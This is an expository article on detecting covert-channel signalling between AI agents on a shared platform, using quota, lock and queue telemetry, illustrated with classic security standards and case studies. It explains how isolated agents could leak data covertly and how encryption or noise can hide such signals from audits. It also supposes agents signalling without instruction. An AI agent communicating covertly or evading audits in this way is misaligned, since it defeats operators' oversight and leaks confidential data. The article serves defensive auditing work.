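# Auditing and Detecting Covert-Channel Use on AI Agent Platforms from Resource Telemetry

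## Covert channels and the resource records of an agent platform

A covert channel lets one program pass information to another, in breach of the system's security policy, by using something not meant for communication. The term comes from Lampson (1973), who asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not leak the data to the program's owner. His example of a covert channel was a program's effect on the system load. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time can observe the machine speeding up and slowing down.

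The same problem arises when several AI agents run on the same computers. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, issuing commands and reading the results. An operator may want to isolate two agents because one handles confidential data or checks the other's work, but the agents will still share processors, disks and usage limits. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system built around agents, includes covert channels among the threats it defends against, and names call frequency, output size and timing differences as possible carriers. Its countermeasures, such as fixed processor time slices and padding of outgoing messages, aim to reduce how much information the channels can carry.

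Some covert channels remain after efforts to reduce them, and security standards since the 1980s have called for operators to be able to audit the use of those that are impractical to remove. On an agent platform, the data for such an audit is resource telemetry, which includes records of quota consumed, locks held, queue waits, memory and processor time.

### Storage channels and timing channels

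Covert channels are usually divided into storage channels and timing channels. This division goes back to *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 1983 to grade the security of its computers. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value or state that the receiver can observe, such as the remaining quota. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long the receiver's operations take.

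Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook to the criteria, keeps the terms "storage channel" and "timing channel" for consistency but sees no fundamental difference between them in theory. On Gligor's account, a channel is a timing channel when the two parties rely on a common clock, and the same channel becomes a storage channel if they synchronise by a stored flag instead. The distinction is still useful for reading telemetry because it suggests looking first at values and states for a storage channel and at durations for a timing channel.

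### Why access control does not stop signalling

Jonathan Millen learned about covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, an American research organisation, where a team was developing an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system, for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that he had just finished proving that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of access rules for classified information under which a process may not read data above its own security level or write data to a lower one. Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, because the lower-level process could detect that the quota was gone.

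The proof may have been correct. It concerned who may read and write which data, and neither process broke those rules. The high-level process requested disk space, as it was entitled to. The low-level process also requested disk space, and whether the kernel granted that request depended on what the high-level process had done, which is enough to convey a 0 or a 1. Tighter file permissions would not have prevented this. Millen writes that explaining covert channels took a different kind of model, one that recognised their existence, which access-control models did not. A separate disk allowance for each security level would close this channel. Gligor considers such partitioning effective against some channels but not possible in every case, since it may reduce performance.

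Shared resources other than the quota can also carry messages. In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels on Multics, a time-sharing system with mandatory access controls, were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes running on a large installation at MIT. A phrase typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter. The sender transmitted the phrase by reading or not reading pages of a public file, and the receiver timed its own reads of the same pages. Both did only what the system permitted. Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because a process that may have to wait as a result of what another does can observe the wait.

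These first-hand recollections establish that such channels work on real machines, in Mullen's case under average load. They are much weaker evidence of how often anyone uses one with bad intent. On malicious use, Millen offers only Bob Morris's one-word answer at a workshop, "Yes", and describes no case.

### What counts as covert

Whether a channel is covert depends on the security policy in force. Gligor points out that a signal from A to B is a breach under a policy that forbids all information flow between them, but may be authorised under one that allows flow in one direction. He also argues that the concept of a covert channel is irrelevant where programs may share files at their owners' discretion, because a malicious program there can leak information openly. The same reasoning should apply to agents, so an operator who has not specified which agents may communicate, or who lets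 them all write to a shared folder, has no covert channels to look for.

Agents that are allowed to communicate only about certain subjects could hide forbidden content inside permitted messages. Millen calls this information hiding and gives the example of a secret stored in the least significant bits of a picture. Detecting it requires examining the messages, and resource telemetry will be of little help.

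A covert channel also needs a willing sender, unlike a side channel, where the source of the information is unwitting. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) gives the side-channel example of a virtual machine on a public cloud whose normal operation leaks information to a malicious neighbour on the same hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) distinguishes the two by insider help, which a side channel does not require. The same hardware can often be used for either. Ge and colleagues treat the covert channel as the worst case for the amount leaked, because the sender cooperates.

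A covert channel's willing sender makes detection easier, at least in principle. The sender must make its resource use depend on the message as well as on its task, and a detector can search for that extra dependence. The source of a side channel is only doing its normal work, so its own records contain nothing unusual.

### What an agent platform shares and records

An agent platform is the software that starts AI agents, runs their tool calls and shares computing resources among them. A tool call is an action that an agent asks the platform to run, such as running a test suite or searching files. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents make these calls. The language model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The platform starts a new process to run the tool and returns the output to the model, which then decides on the next step.

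All this takes place inside a container, an isolated set of processes with its own view of the file system. The isolation is partial because containers on one machine share a kernel, processors and memory. On Linux, the kernel places a container's processes in a control group, measures the group's resource use and enforces limits on it. Zheng and colleagues sampled processor and memory use once a second and logged the type and timestamps of each tool call. During ordinary coding work, memory use changed by up to 2.9 gigabytes from one sample to the next.

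Agents on the same platform can share files and locks as well as hardware, as two accounts from practice show. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents at the AI company Anthropic, each in its own container, on one codebase. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which served as a lock, to a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another, and the project's history still shows which locks the agents took. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a larger system at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, with several hundred agents on one machine and timestamped logs of every agent message, system action and command output. In the final design, the worker agents do not communicate with one another, but they share a disk, and Lin notes that common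 programming tools such as Git rely on shared locks.

Neither team was enforcing a security policy. Carlini's agents were supposed to see each other's locks, and Lin isolated his workers to improve throughput. But on a platform where two agents are forbidden to communicate, the same arrangements would give them a way to signal. The three shared resources that matter most here are quotas, locks and job queues. A quota caps the use of something, and it can link two agents only if both draw on the same allowance. A lock lets one agent at a time use a file or a task. A job queue holds tool calls until a machine is free to run them.

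| Shared resource | What a sender could change | What a receiver could notice | What the platform can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | How much of the common allowance remains | A lower balance, or a refusal of its own request | Each agent's consumption over time, and each refusal |
| Lock | Whether the lock is free, and for how long | Its own attempt fails or has to wait | Which agent took and released the lock, and when |
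| Job queue | How much work stands ahead of other jobs | Its own job starts late | When each job arrived, started and finished |

Each row has a precedent in older systems. Gligor describes "resource-exhaustion" channels, in which the sender uses up a resource or leaves some of it, and "event-count" channels, in which the sender only changes a count that the receiver can query. A shared quota allows both. Lampson showed that the interlocks that stop two programs from opening a file at once can serve as a shared true-or-false variable. The job queue most resembles Gligor's processor-scheduling channel, in which the receiver measures how long it waits for its turn. Lampson and Gligor were writing about processes on time-shared computers, so applying their work to tool calls is an inference. It seems fairly safe to infer that the channels exist, because that requires only that one agent's wait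 or refusal depend on another's demand, but we can't infer how fast they would run between agents.

The last column of the table describes what a platform can record, but a given platform may record less. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, timed each tool call as a single interval, from the model's request to the return of the result. That was enough for their study of workloads, but on a platform with a job queue, the same measurement would combine the time a call waits for a machine with the time it runs.

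### Bandwidth, noise and the two error rates

Suppose two agents that are forbidden to communicate share a disk quota, and one can use it to send the other one bit every ten seconds. The bandwidth of the channel, the rate at which it can carry information, is then 0.1 bits per second. (Engineers properly measure bandwidth in hertz, and Gligor concedes that the covert-channel usage is an abuse of terminology.) In eight minutes, about the median length of the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues timed, the sender can send 48 bits, or six letters at eight bits each.

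A covert channel too slow to leak much of a document can still leak a password. Millen gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second and in about 85 minutes at a tenth of a bit per second.

Other agents draw on the same quota, and their ordinary load will sometimes make a 0 look like a 1 or the reverse. This is noise. If it spoils one reading in ten, independently of the others, about five of the 48 bits arrive wrong. The parties can correct errors by adding redundancy, which costs them speed, and information theory gives the best rate they can hope for. With a probability *p* of error, each reading can carry at most

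1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.1 this comes to 0.53, so the eight minutes carry about 25 reliable bits instead of 48. The formula reaches zero only at *p* = 0.5, when the readings are no better than coin tosses. Lampson had already observed that a suitable encoding will get information through as long as the sender has any effect on the system, however small. Gligor cites a bandwidth loss of up to about 75% from other processes, but advises analysts to calculate a channel's maximum bandwidth as if the sender and receiver were alone, because they can't count on the noise being there.

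On a platform with 16 agents, the size of Carlini's team, this pair is one of 120. Suppose it is the only pair signalling, and a detector examines the records of every pair. The detector has a true-positive rate (the share of real signalling that it flags) of 90% and a false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that it flags) of 5%, both invented for this example. It will catch the signalling pair nine times in ten, but it will also flag about six of the 119 innocent pairs. An investigator therefore starts with about seven suspect pairs, at most one of which is signalling, and cannot tell which from the alarm alone.

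Ordinary work can produce patterns in two agents' resource records that look like covert signalling. In an early version of Lin's system, agents building a web browser coordinated through a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents slowed to the throughput of between one and three and spent most of their time waiting. Lock records from such a run would repeatedly show one agent holding the lock while another waited, and signalling through a lock could leave much the same trace.

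## The requirement to audit channel use instead of removing every channel

The US Department of Defense (1985) required its offices to use the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, often called the Orange Book, to evaluate systems that handle classified or other sensitive information. The criteria grade systems in seven classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 at the top. One of the basic requirements behind the grades is accountability, which means a system must keep and protect enough audit information to trace an action that affects security to the party responsible.

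Requirements for covert channels begin at class B2. The class descriptions in *Orange Book Parts I and II* require the developer of a B2 system to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one. The system must be able to audit events that could be used to exploit the channels found. If the audit cannot detect the use of a known storage channel, the documentation must state that channel's bandwidth. These requirements do not oblige the developer to remove any channel. The disk-quota channel that Schiller described at MITRE could stay in a B2 system as long as the system could audit the disk-space requests the channel relied on, or the developer disclosed the channel's bandwidth.

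Class B3 extends the search to timing channels and requires the system to monitor events that may indicate an imminent violation. The system must notify the security administrator immediately when these events accumulate past a threshold and, if they continue, take the least disruptive action that ends them. But the requirement to audit covert-channel use still covers only storage channels. Read literally, it would apply to a quota or lock shared by two AI agents, where the receiver learns something when a request is refused, but not to a job queue, where it learns something from how long a job waits.

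### The bandwidth figures

The bandwidth thresholds come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which is advice to developers, and not from the rule itself. A bandwidth above 100 bits per second counts as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it did not seem appropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could output it. Channels below one bit per second are acceptable in most environments, but the system should, wherever possible, be able to audit the use of any channel above one bit in ten seconds. The channel in the earlier example, where two agents share a disk quota, runs at exactly this auditing threshold.

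Gligor turns the figures into a handling policy, which comes to roughly this:

| Maximum bandwidth of the channel | What to do about it |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Keep it out of a secure system |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Eliminate it, or reduce it to 1 bit per second, wherever possible; audit what remains |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate it wherever possible; otherwise accept it and audit its use |
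| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |

Gligor's estimates for the Secure Xenix operating system show how the policy would apply. In one channel, the sender either fills a table that the system needs for opening files or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. This channel can carry 47.63 bits per second, so the developer should remove it or slow it by a factor of about 48, and provide a way to audit it if neither is practical. In another, the receiver learns whether a directory is empty by trying to delete it. This channel can carry 0.512 bits per second, so the developer may leave it in place if it can't be removed at a reasonable cost, but the system should be able to audit it.

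Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. They rest on little more than a judgement that reducing covert channels lowers performance and that one bit per second is tolerable in most places. He argues that the right limits depend on the application, so nobody can set them while designing or evaluating a general-purpose system.

### Satellite images and an encryption key

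Suppose a system processes classified satellite images of 512 by 512 pixels at eight bits each, or 2,097,152 bits per image. Leaking one image over a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about 210 seconds. Gligor rounds this to 200, which gives 18 images an hour. The application uses up to 10,000 images, so an hour of continuous leaking would disclose less than 0.2% of them, and leaking them all would take more than three weeks. Gligor considers this threat negligible and thinks an audit would very probably detect a channel used for that long. The limit for this system could be 10,000 bits per second or more, although information about where the images came from may need separate protection.

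Now suppose the secret is a 64-bit encryption key valid for an eight-hour login session, and the channel carries only 0.1 bits per second. The key leaks in 64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, so the receiver can use it for almost 98% of the session. Gligor doubts that an audit would catch such brief use of the channel. He suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key takes nearly nine hours to leak, so it expires before the leak is complete.

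The acceptable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million. The guideline's figures are wrong for both cases. They would rule out the image channel, which does little harm, and put the key channel on the border of those an operator may ignore. A better limit would be the length of the secret divided by how long it stays valuable. For the key, that is 64 bits over 28,800 seconds, or about 0.0022 bits per second, close to Gligor's figure.

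Even that calculation assumes a channel with a steady rate. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a noiseless channel that keeps slowing down: the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, and the third takes four. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n* / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as the message gets longer. The channel's capacity, its long-run rate, is therefore zero, yet the receiver gets a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang propose also judging channels by a "small message criterion", which considers how long a message is and how faithfully it arrives. Coding agents often run for only a few minutes, so the total number of bits one could send during a task may matter more than any long-run rate.

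### The argument for auditing

The arguments for auditing vary in strength. According to the guideline, some slow channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design. Reducing their bandwidth can be expensive and can slow the system for legitimate users, whereas auditing them supposedly does not. Auditing also lets administrators detect serious leaks and correct them through their procedures. Gligor adds that the prospect of detection discourages people from using a channel.

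Some channels seem hard to avoid, at least in systems that have to be reliable as well as secret. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a payroll database. A program at a low security level sends a request to a program at a high level to calculate an employee's pay from the hours worked, and afterwards resets the hours. If the high-level program acknowledges that it has finished, it can signal by varying when it sends the acknowledgement. One proposed design closes this channel by immediately giving the low-level program an empty reply and keeping old versions of the hours for the high-level program to read later. But then the low-level program gets no confirmation that its request arrived, and because storage is limited, the system may delete the right version of the hours before the high-level program has read it.

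Removing a channel can reduce performance a lot or very little. If memory is divided into fixed partitions, some may sit unused while other processes run short. If a system lets only processes of the same security level run at the same time, and every waiting process has a different level, all but one of its processors will sit idle. Gligor also gives cases where the loss is small. Assigning process identifiers at random instead of in sequence has a negligible effect on performance. "Fuzzy time", a technique that blurs the clocks available to user processes, reduced a VAX computer's performance by about 5 to 6%. For resource-exhaustion channels, a developer can delay only the error message that a process receives when the resource has run out, which doesn't slow normal operation because such errors are rare. These errors may not be rare on an agent platform. Agents in Lin's early system spent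 most of their time waiting for a lock. Where agents run into shared limits that often, extra delays would slow down a lot of innocent work.

The guideline gives no measurements to support the claim that auditing takes few resources. The Department of Defense wanted operators to be able to select which events to record, in order to limit the expense. The main burden, though, is probably investigating false alarms rather than storage and processing. Gligor lists the inability to distinguish the use of a channel from innocuous use of the same system functions among the fundamental problems of covert-channel auditing, so someone has to investigate the false alarms that result. The guideline discusses how auditing affects the computer's speed but not how it affects the investigator's workload. Gligor also regards auditing as impractical for some timing channels that arise in shared hardware.

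Deterrence requires the most from an audit because, according to Gligor, it works only if the audit mechanism can detect channel use unambiguously, so that users can be sure of getting caught. He also points out that the criteria require only the ability to audit covert channels. A system can therefore comply even if its operator leaves auditing off, and users who know this have less reason to worry. Even an effective audit may push users to other channels. Gligor thinks the directory channel in Secure Xenix may deter users because it is noiseless and therefore easier to audit correctly, but that some noisier channels may be more attractive because they are harder to audit correctly.

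The guideline's own claim, that administrators can detect and correct a leak, is more modest and easier to defend. It holds only if the operator keeps the records and somebody examines them in time. That person would have weeks for the satellite images but less than 11 minutes for the key.

### Proctor and Neumann's objection

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, reject the premise that slow channels are acceptable. They find it hard to believe that many security officers worry about how quickly data leaks instead of whether it leaks. A very noisy channel might carry only a millionth of a usable bit per second. A malicious user would then wait almost twelve days, instead of about a second, for the classified answer to a yes-or-no question, but would still get it. They also dispute what they see as the assumption behind the usual practice, that a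 channel too hard for a developer to remove must be too hard for anyone to exploit.

They allow exceptions. Covert channels are harmless where every user has clearance for all the data. They are mostly harmless where no program on the system could contain a Trojan horse (hidden code working for a malicious user). To be confident of that, an installation would need experts to check every program, and could have no compilers or command interpreters, since someone might use them to create new code. A platform for coding agents can hardly meet this condition, because its agents write and run new code. Slow leaks are also tolerable if the data will no longer be sensitive by the time it gets out, or if an attack would cost more than the data is worth.

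Their alternative begins with how systems share resources. Most systems allocate them dynamically, according to current demand, so one level's load affects the service that another gets. Proctor and Neumann describe three strategies that avoid this:

- Static allocation gives each security level a fixed share. It is simple but wasteful, because one level's unused time is of no help to another.
- Delayed allocation lets higher levels borrow what lower levels are not using. When a lower level wants its share back, it waits equally long whether or not anyone had borrowed it, so the wait tells it nothing.
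- Manual allocation changes the shares only in response to inputs that untrusted programs cannot influence, such as people logging in and out.

They doubt that anyone could apply these strategies to every resource inside the kernel of a general-purpose computer. So they recommend that each security level have its own processors, and that levels share only simpler devices, such as specially designed disk drives. Nobody had yet built such a drive when they proposed this, and they were not certain that it would be free of covert channels.

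Two years later, Moskowitz and Kang hypothesized that covert channels can never be totally eliminated in many practical high-assurance systems, and used a payroll example to show why. Their position is closer to Proctor and Neumann's than it looks, because the disagreement is largely about what an application can do without. Proctor and Neumann accept that a practical system apparently cannot send data reliably to a higher level without creating a covert channel, and would leave part of the job to people. Moskowitz and Kang treat reliability as a requirement, so they try to reduce the channel instead.

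Proctor and Neumann seem to have the better argument when two agents have no need to exchange anything. Moskowitz and Kang themselves treat a system that requires no flow from low to high as two separate systems. If one agent handles confidential data and another has nothing to do with it, neither needs acknowledgements from the other, and an operator can put them on separate machines with separate quotas. Buying a machine for every agent would be expensive on a platform like Lin's, which has several hundred agents on one computer. But Proctor and Neumann handle a similar problem, a system with hundreds of security levels, by grouping levels that exactly the same users may see, since a leak within such a group gives nobody new information. Agents that may communicate freely could likewise share a machine, so the operator would need one machine per group. The groups might still share something,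 such as a limit on calls to the language model, and auditing would have a role there.

### The requirement in current standards

The Common Criteria (2022) are an international catalogue of security requirements. Whoever writes a product's security specification selects the requirements that apply. The catalogue calls covert channels "illicit information flows" and offers four options for handling them. A product may limit the flows (FDP_IFF.3), eliminate some of them (FDP_IFF.4), eliminate all of them (FDP_IFF.5), or monitor them "for specified and maximum capacities" (FDP_IFF.6). These options resemble Gligor's policy of eliminating, limiting and auditing channels, but their descriptions give no figures in bits per second. For FDP_IFF.6, the catalogue also suggests that administrators might turn the monitoring on and off and change the maximum capacity at which it occurs. This fits Gligor's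 argument that limits should depend on where and how people use the system.

The Common Criteria monitoring requirement is weaker than the 1985 rule. A developer who wanted a B2 grade had to provide the ability to audit storage channels, while the newer requirement applies only if a specification includes it. Where a specification covers limited, partially eliminated or monitored flows and also includes audit data generation, the use of "identified" illicit channels should be auditable at the "basic" level of detail, but this is not listed for the "minimal" level. Neither rule covers channels that the developer failed to identify.

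The catalogue remains in use. The volume that contains these requirements has an ISO/IEC counterpart, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), which is a published standard due for revision. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2025) has collected errors in the 2022 edition, along with proposed corrections.

### An equivalent rule for agent platforms

These standards cover human users and the programs they run. Applying them to AI agents is an inference, and the part about deterrence is the least certain.

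Deterrence, as Gligor describes it, works on people. Someone who plants a process that leaks data through a disk quota may fear dismissal or prosecution if an audit detects it. The same should hold for people who instruct agents, such as an employee who sets up two agents to smuggle out a client's data. It is less clear how audits would affect agents that start signalling without anyone's instruction. The prospect of detection could affect them only if they had information that audits take place and their training had made their behaviour depend on what happens after detection. An agent that runs for a single eight-minute task cannot be dismissed from a job, although its developer might retrain the model behind it.

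An operator could test whether auditing deters agents by telling only some of them about the audit. But the comparison would rely on the same detector as the audit, so if the informed agents set off fewer alarms, they might be signalling less, or the detector might be missing more of what they do. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to justify an audit of agents by what it detects than by what it might deter. This makes the 1985 compromise of auditing channels instead of removing them all somewhat less attractive, because detecting a leak afterwards does not prevent it.

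A rule for agent platforms might then have five parts:

1. The operator specifies which agents may not communicate, and lists every quota, lock, queue and other resource that those agents share.
2. For each shared resource, the operator estimates how fast one agent could signal to another, and how many bits it could send in the time available, assuming that no other agent gets in the way.
3. The operator gives the agents separate allowances or separate machines wherever the cost is acceptable, and in every case where a leak of a few bits would do serious harm.
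4. For each resource that the agents still share, the platform records its use whenever the estimate exceeds a limit based on the secret at stake.
5. The operator documents every known channel whose use the records cannot reveal, along with its bandwidth.

This requirement differs from the rule for class B2 in two ways. The platform must keep records, not just be able to keep them, because an agent may finish its task before anyone turns auditing on. The requirement also covers timing channels, because job queues are among the resources agents are most likely to share.

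The limit should account for all the time that two agents spend running together. At 0.1 bits per second, an agent can send only 48 bits of a 64-bit key during one eight-minute task, but if the receiver can save those bits, it can get the rest during a second task. For agents that run together for eight hours a day, the limit for a key that changes daily would be about 0.002 bits per second, the same as in Gligor's example.

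Sometimes no limit on bandwidth will be low enough. Suppose one agent checks another's work, and the operator wants to keep secret which of two files the checking agent will inspect. The answer is a single bit, which takes ten seconds to send at a tenth of a bit per second. An audit would probably miss it, because the audit would have to distinguish one deliberate refusal or delay from all those that ordinary load produces. Here the operator would do better to give the two agents no shared resources.

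## What an audit trail must record to show that a channel was used

If two agents that may not communicate still share a quota, a lock or a queue, the operator needs records that would reveal signalling through it. Gligor offers a way to work out what to record. He represents each covert channel as a triple:

⟨variable; altering operation, viewing operation⟩

The variable is a value or state inside the trusted part of the system. The sender changes it with the altering operation, and the receiver detects the change with the viewing operation. In Schiller's disk-quota channel, the variable is the remaining disk space, and both operations are requests for space, made by a high-level sender and a low-level receiver. Some channels need several operations of each type because the two parties may have to prepare for the next bit. In Schiller's channel, the high-level process has to free the space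 before it can send a different bit.

The triple suggests a simple rule: the audit trail should record every operation that alters or views the variable, and name the variable each time. In principle, these records are necessary and sufficient to show that a channel was used, but Gligor finds the rule hard to follow in practice.

An auditor first has to know which triples exist. One way to find them is to build a shared resource matrix, a table with a row for each operation and a column for each variable, and mark whether each operation reads or modifies each variable. A variable whose column contains both marks may be a channel. The auditor also has to trace indirect reads. If the system sets *x* according to *y*, an operation that reads *x* also indirectly reads *y*. Gligor applied the method to three variables using only the Xenix reference manuals, then compared the result with an automated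 analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The matrix based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An operator who works from an agent platform's documentation should expect similar omissions. Analysing the source code by hand is more thorough, but it took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix.

### What the records have to establish

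Gligor sets four requirements for auditing covert channels. An investigator must be able to tell that a channel, or at least a type of channel, was used, and to identify the sender and receiver. Users must not be able to bypass the audit, and the audit must avoid false detections.

Standard audit records make these demands difficult to meet. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) lists what a record must contain: the date and time, the user on whose behalf the program was acting, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the name of any file or other object involved. Higher classes add the object's security level. At class B2, the 1985 criteria extend auditing to events that may exercise covert storage channels, but the list of required information stays the same. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by writing more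 records of the old kind, without naming the variable in any of them.

The invented log below shows why that matters. Agents A and B share a disk quota, and the last two columns are not part of the standard record.

| Time | Agent | Operation | Outcome | Allowance | Space left before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | A | Write file | Success | Shared workspace | 30 MB, 0 MB |
| 10:00:07 | B | Write file | Failure | Shared workspace | 0 MB, 0 MB |
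| 10:00:12 | A | Delete file | Success | Shared workspace | 0 MB, 30 MB |
| 10:00:17 | B | Write file | Success | Shared workspace | 30 MB, 29 MB |

An investigator can't tell from the first four columns whether A's first write contributed to B's failure. A may have written to a different disk, or a third agent may have used up the space. The additional columns show that A took the last 30 megabytes and that B's request failed as a result. The investigator still can't tell whether A meant to send anything, since A may have been compiling a program and then deleting its temporary files.

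Another difficulty is that one operation can both view and alter a variable, as B's second write does. B learns from the write's success that there is space again, but the write also uses up a megabyte, which A might notice. According to Gligor, an auditor can sometimes infer from an error that an operation viewed a particular variable. If the operation succeeds, it may have viewed the variable, altered it or done neither. Gligor therefore wants the record to name the variable whenever an operation associated with a channel succeeds. On most systems, such operations will succeed far more often than they fail.

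Errors can be ambiguous too, because several channels may share one operation. A Unix program that tries to create a file gets the same error whether the system's table of open files is full or there is no space left for inodes, the entries that describe files. Each shortage is the basis of a separate channel. An agent platform would have the same problem if it returned one "limit exceeded" message both for too many calls to the language model and for too much text. Naming a single variable in each record may still not be enough, since a user can sometimes infer the state of one variable from an error about another. The auditor then has to examine together all the channels that share the operation.

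These difficulties also make it hard to tell the sender from the receiver. Even if every record names its variable, both agents may appear to alter and view it, because a receiver often has to tell the sender that it is ready for the next bit. Gligor notes that this synchronisation may look the same as data transfer. Knowing what each agent had access to can help identify the possible sender, though it doesn't establish that anything was sent. If A had read a confidential file and B had not, any leak of that file between them went from A to B.

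*On a Pattern-Oriented Model for Intrusion Detection* (Shieh and Gligor, 1997) traces how data moves between users and files. Whether data actually flowed depends on the operation, its arguments and the state of the system, so some of the intrusions the model detects may be only potential ones. For a shared quota, the amount an agent requested is an argument, and the balance at that moment is part of the state. If a log omits either, an investigator can identify only operations that might have carried a message.

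### Why an encrypted message looks like noise

Suppose the log is complete and B made 48 requests whose outcome depended on A. An investigator could write a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure and try to read the result. Gligor points out that this will generally not work, because the sender can encrypt the message first. Good encryption produces bits that look random to anyone without the key. Competition for disk space can also produce an irregular series of successes and failures. Gligor thinks an auditor can safely classify only unbroken streams of 0s or of 1s as noise.

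A readable message would be strong evidence of signalling, but the absence of one is not evidence of innocence. A string of 48 random bits would spell a particular six-letter word, chosen in advance, about once in 281 trillion attempts. The evidence is weaker if the investigator tries many ways of decoding the bits and accepts any word that turns up.

The log can still help limit the damage estimate, which the National Computer Security Center counts among the benefits of an audit trail. If each of B's 48 requests could only succeed or fail, and B learned nothing from their timing, then B received at most 48 bits through this channel.

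### Audits of Secure Xenix and Trusted Solaris

Gligor and Shiuh-Pyng Shieh studied these problems on Secure Xenix in 1990. The audit systems of the time recorded who performed an operation, on what object and with what outcome, but had no field for the channel's variable. A system that did no more than the criteria required would miss many uses of its channels, since the records of successful operations looked much alike. Their solution included fields for the variables and rules for filling them in. Shieh and Gligor (1996) describe an audit system with two components, an enhanced mechanism for collecting records and a tool for analysing them. Both are necessary, because the collection mechanism has to capture the variable when the operation takes place, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards, and the analysis has to match one user's alterations of the variable with another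 user's views of it.

At least one commercial system had special records for covert channels. *Auditable events*, a list of the log entries in a version of Unix, includes one event type for covert channels above a threshold and another for "every occurrence of covert channels above threshold". Both event types appear only under UNIX System V Release 4.1 with its Enhanced Security Utilities. With a special event type, an investigator doesn't have to search through ordinary file operations, but someone must still decide in advance which operations will trigger it.

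A list of event types also does not guarantee that the audit will detect anything. In *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, DeJong (1995) tested this on Trusted Solaris 1.1, a version of Sun's operating system. It was a class B1 product, so its developer did not have to search for covert channels. DeJong looked for storage channels in the internal databases shared by processes at different security levels, where one process could cause effects or errors that another could observe. He then wrote programs to exploit the channels he found and used the resulting audit trails to evaluate whether the mechanisms available to a security administrator could detect the exploitation.

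An agent platform's operator could run the same kind of test by having two test agents signal through a shared quota while the usual telemetry runs. The operator would know when each bit was sent, and could check whether an investigator with only the records can find the altering and viewing events. If the investigator can't find them on an otherwise idle platform, finding them on a busy one is very unlikely. Passing the test would be less conclusive, because it would not measure how often the same records make innocent agents look guilty. Measuring that requires a separate run under ordinary load.

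### Applying the triple to a quota, a lock and a queue

Common telemetry is mostly meant to keep a system running well. Besides the control-group counters on Linux, it includes pressure metrics, which give the share of recent time in which processes stalled for lack of processor time, memory or disk access. Lock-wait logs help engineers find programs that block one another, and queue logs help them decide when to add machines. None of these uses requires identifying a sender and a receiver, so each source tends to leave out part of the triple.

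| Resource | Altering event | Viewing event | Fields the audit trail needs | What common telemetry leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | An agent uses or releases part of a shared allowance | Another agent's request succeeds or fails, or it queries the balance | Agent, tool call, allowance, amount requested, balance before and after, outcome, time | Control-group counters give a group's total use, and may count how often it reached a limit, but not who caused a refusal or who queried the balance |
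| Lock | An agent takes or releases the lock | Another agent's attempt fails or waits, or it checks whether the lock is free | Lock, holder, requester, tool call, times of attempt, grant and release, outcome | Lock-wait logs may omit short waits, attempts that fail at once, and mere checks |
| Queue | An agent adds or cancels jobs, or makes a job take longer | Another agent's job starts late, or the queue rejects it | Agent, tool call, queue, machine, times of arrival, start and finish, jobs ahead, rejections | Queue logs may give only the average wait or length; pressure metrics measure delay but not which job delayed which |

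Carlini's project is an example of the lock row. Its Git history shows which locks the agents took (altering events) but not the attempts that Git rejected (viewing events). A log of rejections kept by the Git server would supply the missing events.

Queues complicate the triple in two ways. First, a queue can be a storage channel as well as a timing channel. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* warns that if clients can add requests to a finite queue and remove them, one client can signal to another by whether the queue is full. The audit trail must therefore record every rejection as well as every wait. Second, the sender can delay the receiver indirectly. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) describes a channel in which the sender uses up something that the processes ahead of the receiver need before they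 can run. Those processes take longer, so the receiver starts late, even though the sender and the receiver have not used the same resource.

A log of such a queue would link the receiver's delay to the innocent jobs ahead of it. To trace the delay back to the sender, an investigator also needs to know what those jobs were waiting for and who was using it. According to He and Gligor, only the receiver in a timing channel needs a clock, which may be outside the system. The viewing event may therefore leave no record of its own, because the platform can record that a job started late but not that the agent noticed.

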